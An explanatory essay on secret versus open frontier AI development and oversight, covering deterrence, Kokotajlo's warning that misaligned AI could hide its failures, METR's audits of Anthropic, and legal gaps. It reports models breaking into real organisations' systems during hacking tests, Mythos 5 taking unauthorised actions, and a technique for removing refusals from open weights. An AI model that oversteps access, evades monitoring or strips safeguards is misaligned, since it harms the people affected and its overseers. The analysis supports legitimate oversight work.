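That June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, that officials in Washington would grow sombre around 2026 or 2027 and begin asking whether they needed such a project. He expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. He thought AI would become a decisive military technology, and in *Lock Down the Labs* he argued that private companies were not remotely ready to protect it from foreign spies.

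Aschenbrenner was largely right about the mood in government. In 2026 officials became alarmed by Mythos, gave the NSA a role in testing new models and briefly forced two of Anthropic's models off the market. But there is no public sign of a merged project. The companies still own their models and compete with one another, and the government mostly buys from them. The nearest thing to the commission's proposal is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project. It gives scientists AI tools and access to government data and supercomputers, but it isn't secret and doesn't aim to build general AI before China. Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, so it's too early to call his main forecast wrong.

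*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* replied to him that governments had not taken over electricity, aerospace or the internet, although all three mattered to the military. A reader objected that AI differs from those technologies because only a few organisations can afford training, the hardest step, much as only a few countries could enrich uranium. That difference makes a takeover easier, but it doesn't give a government a reason to attempt one. So far American officials have got much of what they want by threatening the companies' sales.

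### Would rivals allow it?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that no great power would let a rival build superintelligent AI alone, because that rival could then dominate the others. Other states would respond with spying, then with cyberattacks on the training run and, if those failed, with physical attacks on data centres. The paper argues that fear of such sabotage already deters any state from racing ahead. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

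Secrecy weakens this kind of deterrence. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that such deterrence is stable only if states can see each other's projects well enough to know when to act, and can damage them if necessary. A developer's security would have to be strong enough to stop terrorists but weak enough to let in a foreign intelligence service. The protections the Harrises recommend would therefore make the threat of sabotage less credible. A state that suspected a hidden project but could not find it might also attack the wrong data centre.

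Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. A government would start one only if it believed the winner would gain decisive military power, but then it should also expect its rivals to see the project as a mortal threat and perhaps go to war to stop it. An AI that powerful might also escape its makers' control. If it didn't, the few people in charge could become too strong for a democracy to restrain. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both sides would do better to cooperate, provided each can trust the other to stop.

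The argument works well against an openly declared race for total dominance. It is weaker against a government that expects AI to bring a large but limited advantage, like stealth aircraft, since rivals probably wouldn't start a war over that. It also depends on verification, because a country that stopped would be taking a serious risk if a competitor could hide a project big enough to win. The detection studies are somewhat reassuring, because the projects easiest to hide, according to these studies, are much smaller than the leading companies.

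### One project, several, or an allied one

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, leans against merging the Western developers, mainly because a merger would concentrate so much power in one organisation, with no competitor to limit it. A single project would end the race between Western companies, which might leave more time for safety work, but it could also alarm China and speed up the race between countries. The effect on security is unclear, since a government could protect one project better but spies would have only one target.

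Belfield proposes that the United States build frontier models in a joint project with its allies and private companies. It would begin with a pilot, grow if that succeeded and eventually absorb the remaining projects. Allies would join to get access to scarce chips. He expects such a project to be more legitimate and less threatening than one run by a single government or a few technology companies.

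He assumes that training will continue to need enormous amounts of computing, and acknowledges that better methods or training across scattered sites would weaken the case for his plan. An allied project also couldn't be secret in the way the Manhattan Project was, because several parliaments would have to pay for it and every ally would want its own officials inside. It could still keep its weights and methods classified, as allies do with some shared weapons.

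### China's position

There is no public evidence of a secret Chinese project at the frontier of AI. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster speculates that a vast military complex under construction in the capital could hide one. The site covers about 1,500 acres, ten times the area of the Pentagon, and shows signs of underground building. Webster acknowledges that nobody has publicly shown a link to AI. A military site like this can provide an innocent explanation for guards and construction, but a frontier AI project there would still have to release a gigawatt of heat.

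China's army seems to rely on civilian industry for its AI models. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of the army's purchasing documents from the past three years, which show it buying models that developers had trained on American chips or distilled from American models. If the army trains those models further on secret data, it does not need its own frontier programme.

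Chinese officials will face a harder choice when a Chinese company builds a model as good at hacking as Mythos. One of Z.ai's founders said in June that this would happen before the end of 2026. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, the government could license such models, allow their release, or keep them inside laboratories and ministries. Under the third option, the state would have a secret capability developed by a company rather than by a secret state laboratory.

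A full merger would give China its best chance of catching up. The AI Futures Project argues that the computing power of a single project is what matters, and that China could catch up or even lead if it concentrated its chips better than the United States does. China has roughly 10% of the world's AI computing power. If pooled, that would be about ten times DeepSeek's share and probably more than OpenAI's, but less than Google's. To pool it, the government would have to take chips from every Chinese developer. Outsiders might first notice when Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek stopped releasing new models.

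## What does each setting do to safety oversight?

Secret state programmes get the least outside oversight, and governments have repeatedly used classification to hide their accidents. AI companies have begun to let a few outsiders examine their internal models, but limit what they can publish. Anyone can test an open-weight model for dangers, but if they find one, the developer can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

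| Test | Classified state programme | Company-internal model | Restricted release | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can examine it | Cleared staff and officials | Staff, and evaluators the company lets in | Chosen partners and government testers, usually without the weights | Anyone with enough computing power |
| Who can stop it | The head of government, or a legislature that knows about it | The company, or a government with legal power over it | The company, or a government that threatens its sales | Nobody, once people have copies |
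| Who learns of accidents | The programme's leaders | The company, and regulators if the law requires a report | The company, and perhaps its partners | Whoever notices, with no duty to report |
| Who can speak out | Staff, through official channels, since leaking is a crime | Staff, who risk their jobs | Partners, within their contracts | Anyone |
| Who can steal or misuse it | Spies, insiders and the government itself | Spies, insiders and the company's leaders | The same people, plus partners' staff | Anyone, without needing to steal it |

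No setting does well on every test. Letting more people examine a model usually lets more people misuse it too.

### How secret programmes handled danger

In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller warned colleagues at Berkeley that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Its heat could make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and if each fusion released enough energy to cause others, the reaction might keep spreading. Hans Bethe soon found this extremely unlikely, but the physicists kept checking. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the calculation in a Los Alamos report in August 1946, a year after the first bomb test.

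They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would add to hot air with the energy it would lose as radiation. The fire could spread only if the gain was larger. Even when they assumed that nitrogen reacted far more easily than seemed likely, the losses were larger at every temperature. The margin was smallest at a little over 100 billion degrees, where the losses were about 1.6 times the gains. No bomb then planned could heat enough air to that temperature. The three physicists still recommended more work, because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

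This was careful safety work done under unusually good conditions. The project employed many of the world's best nuclear physicists, who could calculate the answer from known laws and would have died with everyone else if they had got it wrong.

In March 1954, Los Alamos tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that its designers expected to explode with the energy of about six million tons of TNT. The actual figure was 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that lithium-7, the more common form of lithium, would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. Fallout made people ill on Pacific islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. After the boat returned to Japan, the US government could no longer keep the scale of the accident secret.

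The Soviet government hid a deadlier accident for 13 years. On 2 April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air, and at least 66 people died. Doctors treated the first patients without knowing what had made them ill. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away hospital records, but two local pathologists hid tissue samples and notes.

In the 1980s the American biologist Matthew Meselson found the official story plausible. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible, and Meselson led a team to the city that year. The team worked out where the victims had been on 2 April and found that most were in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Outside experts needed access to the city to correct their mistake.

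American officials used secrecy to protect themselves from the public. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the nuclear weapons programme injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, almost all without their informed consent. In an April 1947 memo, the Atomic Energy Commission told staff to keep documents on human experiments secret if they "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". The public didn't learn many of the patients' names until 1993, when the reporter Eileen Welsome published them. The current American classification order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment, but outsiders can't easily tell whether officials obey it.

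For more than four decades, the agencies that made American nuclear weapons also judged whether their own plants were safe. Congress created an independent watchdog, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, only in 1988, after the Chernobyl accident drew attention to the state of the American plants. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), the president appoints up to five nuclear safety experts to the board, with the Senate's approval and no more than three from one party. The Energy Department must let the board into its facilities and respond to its recommendations, but it can reject them.

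In these cases, staff took more care over a danger that threatened everyone, including themselves, than over dangers to patients and neighbours. The sample is small and biased in both directions, because prevented accidents leave little for historians to find and some accidents may still be secret.

### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, thinks a secret AI project would be more dangerous than the Manhattan Project. He makes his case in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. AGI here means AI at least as good as the best people at every mental task.

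1. The first developer to build AGI will probably keep it secret for months while using it to speed up its own research. Its leaders will fear a public backlash, faster rivals and being shut down.
2. Only a few dozen people will then be checking whether the AI is aligned, meaning that it has the goals its makers intended. A similarly small group of executives and officials will decide which warnings to take seriously.
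3. The developer will tell the White House. A president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might stop it, but one who already knew would see the whistleblower as a traitor.
4. Some alignment failures make an AI hide the failure. Hurried development will probably produce at least a few of these, and once AI is more capable than its makers, a single one could be catastrophic.
5. The most likely result is therefore a misaligned AI that its makers trust. If it turns out to be aligned, the same few people will have unprecedented power, which they could use to take over the government.

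Kokotajlo expects arguments about AI as serious as the one over whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but "with fewer calculations and more speculation". Physicists could calculate how fast hot air loses energy, but nobody has comparable laws for predicting what goals a model will learn in training.

The first step has partly held up. Kokotajlo estimated that companies announced a new capability three to nine months after first having it, but Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six weeks after giving staff an early version. Anthropic also disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that it had an unreleased model slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Companies have so far been more open about what they have than he feared, but they had not yet built AGI, which would give them more reason to hide it.

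The fourth step is harder to assess because it depends on how difficult alignment is. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes Anthropic's view that making advanced AI safe could be anything from very easy to impossible. If it is easy, a few dozen people might manage it. But they would also have to know that it was easy, and people who have spent billions on a project are poorly placed to judge that.

Kokotajlo used to think openness would make the race worse. He changed his mind because he now expects rivals to race as hard as they can whatever a company announces, and expects China to learn about the work through spying. He points out that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress more successfully than from Stalin. The claim that rivals already race at full speed seems too strong, since a rumour was enough to start OpenAI's work on the Millennium problems.

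He does not want companies to publish model weights, because terrorists could use them. As a compromise, he proposes that a company publish the scores of its best internal models once they pass an agreed level, and give at least 10,000 outside researchers closely monitored access to every model it uses internally. The company would also publish a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Staff could criticise the safety case in public without asking permission.

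Kokotajlo estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the models. The main practical problem is distillation, since some of those 10,000 people might collect the models' answers to train a rival's model. Heavy monitoring would help, but it might also put off researchers who don't want the company to see their unfinished work.

### What a closed project could do better

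Model weights would be harder to steal from a closed project. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to protect their weights from a determined state without government help.

A single project would also have no domestic rival to race, so it could set one level of danger at which all work stops. Companies find it hard to keep promises to stop. Anthropic's safety policy let it lower its safeguards if a less careful company got ahead. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the policy's third version dropped the company's commitments to slow down or stop on its own when it couldn't be confident about the risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic may be right that stopping alone would achieve little, but a merged project is meant to solve that problem.

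A government that can stop a project may still be unwilling to. Many Manhattan Project scientists joined because they feared a German bomb. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany was not close to building one, yet only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left for reasons of conscience. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and about 70 colleagues signed a petition to President Truman on the use of the bomb against Japan, but it never reached him. Foreign competition would also continue after a merger, so officials would have the same reason to keep going as companies do now.

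Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AI development, but proposes seven safety features in case it does:

- Technical staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever training grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability.
- Anyone on the technical staff could halt a training run, though longer pauses would need approval from more senior people.
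- An expert civilian board would have legal power to forbid training or using a model.
- Auditors would check the safety work, while a separate team estimated the risk of catastrophe.
- A division would follow foreign projects and prepare for crises such as stolen weights.
- A national laboratory would develop ways to verify international agreements on AI.
- Board-approved limits would govern how much research the AI systems could do themselves.

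An engineer who wanted to stop a run would call a designated person who had no contact with the model, so that the model couldn't persuade that person to let the run continue. Within about an hour, the engineer would justify the halt to the auditors and the risk team. If they couldn't settle the matter, the board would decide. An employee whose concern grew more slowly could take it to a panel from outside their chain of command, as employees of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can. A representative could present the case to keep the employee anonymous.

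The board would be much stronger than the one Congress created for nuclear weapons plants, because the project would have to obey it. A supermajority of its members would have to approve risky steps, such as letting staff use a new model. But the president might appoint the members while also running the project, and most people qualified to serve on the board might already work for the project.

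Nobody can yet write a complete safety case for AI much more advanced than today's, as Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges. If the board enforced its own rule, it would probably have to stop the project for long periods. A government that had started the project to beat China would be tempted to weaken the rule instead.

American law also gives uncertain protection to a contractor who warns that a model is dangerous. The danger has to be "substantial and specific", which would be hard to prove while experts disagree about whether it exists. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

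### Outside examiners in company laboratories

In February and March 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says the companies removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from exceptions it identifies.

Anthropic went further on 15 October, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and the internal tools that Anthropic's risk staff use, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can make them remove information in a few agreed categories, including customer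 data and model designs. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

METR wrote its next report under the old terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, though it did neither. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

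In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is believable, but readers have to take METR's word for much of the conclusion.

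Anthropic's two versions of the August report show why access matters. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate as a central estimate, but it implied a wider margin than the company had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but concluded that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

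Outside examiners can also help a company find accidents it has missed. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff had searched about 141,000 records of model activity. In August, while gathering records for METR, they found a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

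The British government's AI Security Institute publicly reported an accident in one of its own hacking tests. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and in nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A government body can therefore disclose its mistakes when its work isn't classified and it publishes regularly.

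The pseudonymous writer SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR's new role at Anthropic is meaningless as a check. Gyges points out that some METR staff have close friends at AI companies, that METR works in a building shared with some of these companies' staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing inspectors in big banks, but those regulators can impose penalties. Gyges is right that METR lacks power, but even weak examiners can be useful. Anthropic learned of the January break-in because it was preparing records for METR.

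Whether such examiners succeed depends on what staff feel free to tell them. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. They deny this. According to the Associated Press, Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he said that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

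Outsiders can't settle this dispute without seeing what the researchers shared. The three dismissed researchers said they feared that OpenAI's messages about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety. The messages could have that effect even if OpenAI's account is correct. Staff who don't know what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less than the rules allow. Anthropic has at least told its employees clearly to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues.

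### Open weights

With open weights, researchers don't need a company's permission to look for dangers in a model. They can examine its internal activity, retrain it and repeat one another's experiments on the same version. A company that sells access only to a model's outputs can withdraw the model during a study.

In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models and found that each one's refusal of harmful requests depended largely on a single pattern in its internal activity. When they removed the pattern, the models answered requests they would normally refuse. The finding showed developers how fragile their safeguards were, but it also gave anyone with the weights a way to remove those safeguards using little computing power.

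The developer can't repair copies that other people hold. Moonshot, for example, can publish a safer version of Kimi but can't make anyone use it. It also can't see what people do with copies on their own machines, so it may never learn of an accident.

Openness also provides less oversight than it might seem to. Weights don't reveal the training data or the steps that produced a behaviour, and a model as large as Kimi K3 needs equipment that few university groups can afford. Most people who can examine such models thoroughly work at companies, government institutes and well-funded non-profits. Open weights are therefore most useful for safety research when the model is small or when researchers have outside funding for computers.

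The risk of publishing a model depends on how dangerous it is and how long defenders have had to prepare. Releasing a model that trails the frontier by three months adds little danger if defenders have already used better models to find and fix the flaws it could exploit. If the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, three months would be far too little time to prepare.

### What the law leaves out

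The EU's AI Act gives the least oversight to the programmes that are hardest to observe. It exempts systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company runs them. A model that a company also sells to the public is still covered, so the exemption matters most for models built only for the state.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries, adopted a convention on AI in 2024 with similar gaps. The convention doesn't cover national defence, and it lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security interests, provided that they respect international law.

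The EU's AI Act also exempts research and testing done before a system goes on the market. This exemption could matter for the break-ins at Anthropic and OpenAI, which happened during tests. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the exemption puts the tests out of the Commission's reach, according to The Next Web. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the rules on models it sells, but if these lawyers are right, it may have little power over a test that ends in a break-in.

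California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is unusual because it covers models that a company uses only internally. Since January 2026 the largest developers have had to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from this use. They must also send summaries of their risk assessments to the state's emergency services office, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

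These duties are narrow. Most kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe. In July OpenAI's models broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but Axios reported that state laws did not cover the incident. Incident reports are also confidential, so the public gets only an anonymised yearly summary. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which leaves a secret federal project largely outside it.

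SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, but only if their job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It lists the people they may tell, including the state's attorney general, federal authorities and managers who can fix the problem, but doesn't mention outside evaluators. A safety researcher who took a concern to an outside evaluator such as METR might therefore have less protection than one who took it to a prosecutor, although METR would probably understand it better.

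At federal level, President Trump's June memorandum on AI in national security replaced a Biden-era memorandum, which came with a framework that banned some uses of AI and set minimum precautions for others. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), criticises the new memorandum for having no such framework. Klare, in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), sees the new memorandum as a move towards caution because it requires rigorous testing and forbids "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance of citizens.

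Both readings have some support because they concern different dangers. The tests are meant to make AI reliable and secure for its users, which should prevent some accidents. They do less for the people an agency watches, and banning surveillance that is already unlawful adds little protection.

Axios reported in September that the White House's unpublished framework for reviewing new models includes no process for companies to tell the public about incidents caused by models they haven't released. Officials would not let companies scan or photograph the final text, so even those that saw it are relying on memory. Congress hasn't passed a law on what counts as an incident or who should investigate it, whereas the EU requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

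### Can secret tests have outside checks?

Semafor points out that governments don't use secret methods to approve medicines or test cars, but suspects that the White House has little to hide yet because the testing is so undeveloped. If so, secrecy prevents the people most able to improve these weak tests from seeing them.

Under President Trump's executive order on frontier models, the NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that outside experts with security clearances assess the standard. They would come from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and restrictions on outside work keep them from depending on AI companies for money. The agencies would still make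 the final decision.

The history of cryptography gives some support for this idea. Skipjack, which outside experts reviewed in secret, held up once it was public, whereas Dual_EC, which the NSA reviewed itself, did not. But the research centres depend on government contracts, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the agencies they were checking. If an agency overruled the cleared assessors, they also couldn't tell the public. They would be a stronger check if they had a right to take their objections to Congress.

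Under the same proposal, NIST would publish criteria, based on what an organisation does, for the "trusted partners" who get early access to models. A small water company, for example, could then show that it qualified. It now has no published standard to meet.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) wants the government to publish what triggers a review but keep the tests classified. Export rules on encryption worked this way, with known limits on key length. For AI, the trigger could be the amount of computing used in training, combined with a list of dangerous abilities. De Mooy treats a computing threshold only as a first screen because, on its own, it would miss models that became dangerous through further training that uses little computing.

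She also wants a fixed time limit on reviews, after which the company could release the model unless the government invoked a specific law. Officials would give written reasons for a restriction, and the company could appeal to a different authority. None of this would reveal the test questions. A default in favour of release could be dangerous if officials found a serious problem on the last day, but they could still use their other legal powers if they were willing to name them.

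De Mooy reports that shortly after the order was signed, the administration told CAISI, the government's testing centre, to stop publishing its assessments. She proposes that the government publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. If officials failed to produce these figures, they would have to notify Congress or an inspector general, an internal watchdog with legal access to an agency's records. After repeated failures, the review system would expire unless Congress renewed it.

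Congress can check a secret programme by refusing to fund it, but only if its members know what they are funding. During the Second World War, officials told only a handful of congressional leaders what the Manhattan Project was for. Congress's intelligence committees now receive regular secret briefings, but these don't guarantee that the public finds out about a problem. Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate committee, knew for years that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, but he could only hint at it in public until Edward Snowden leaked documents about it in 2013.
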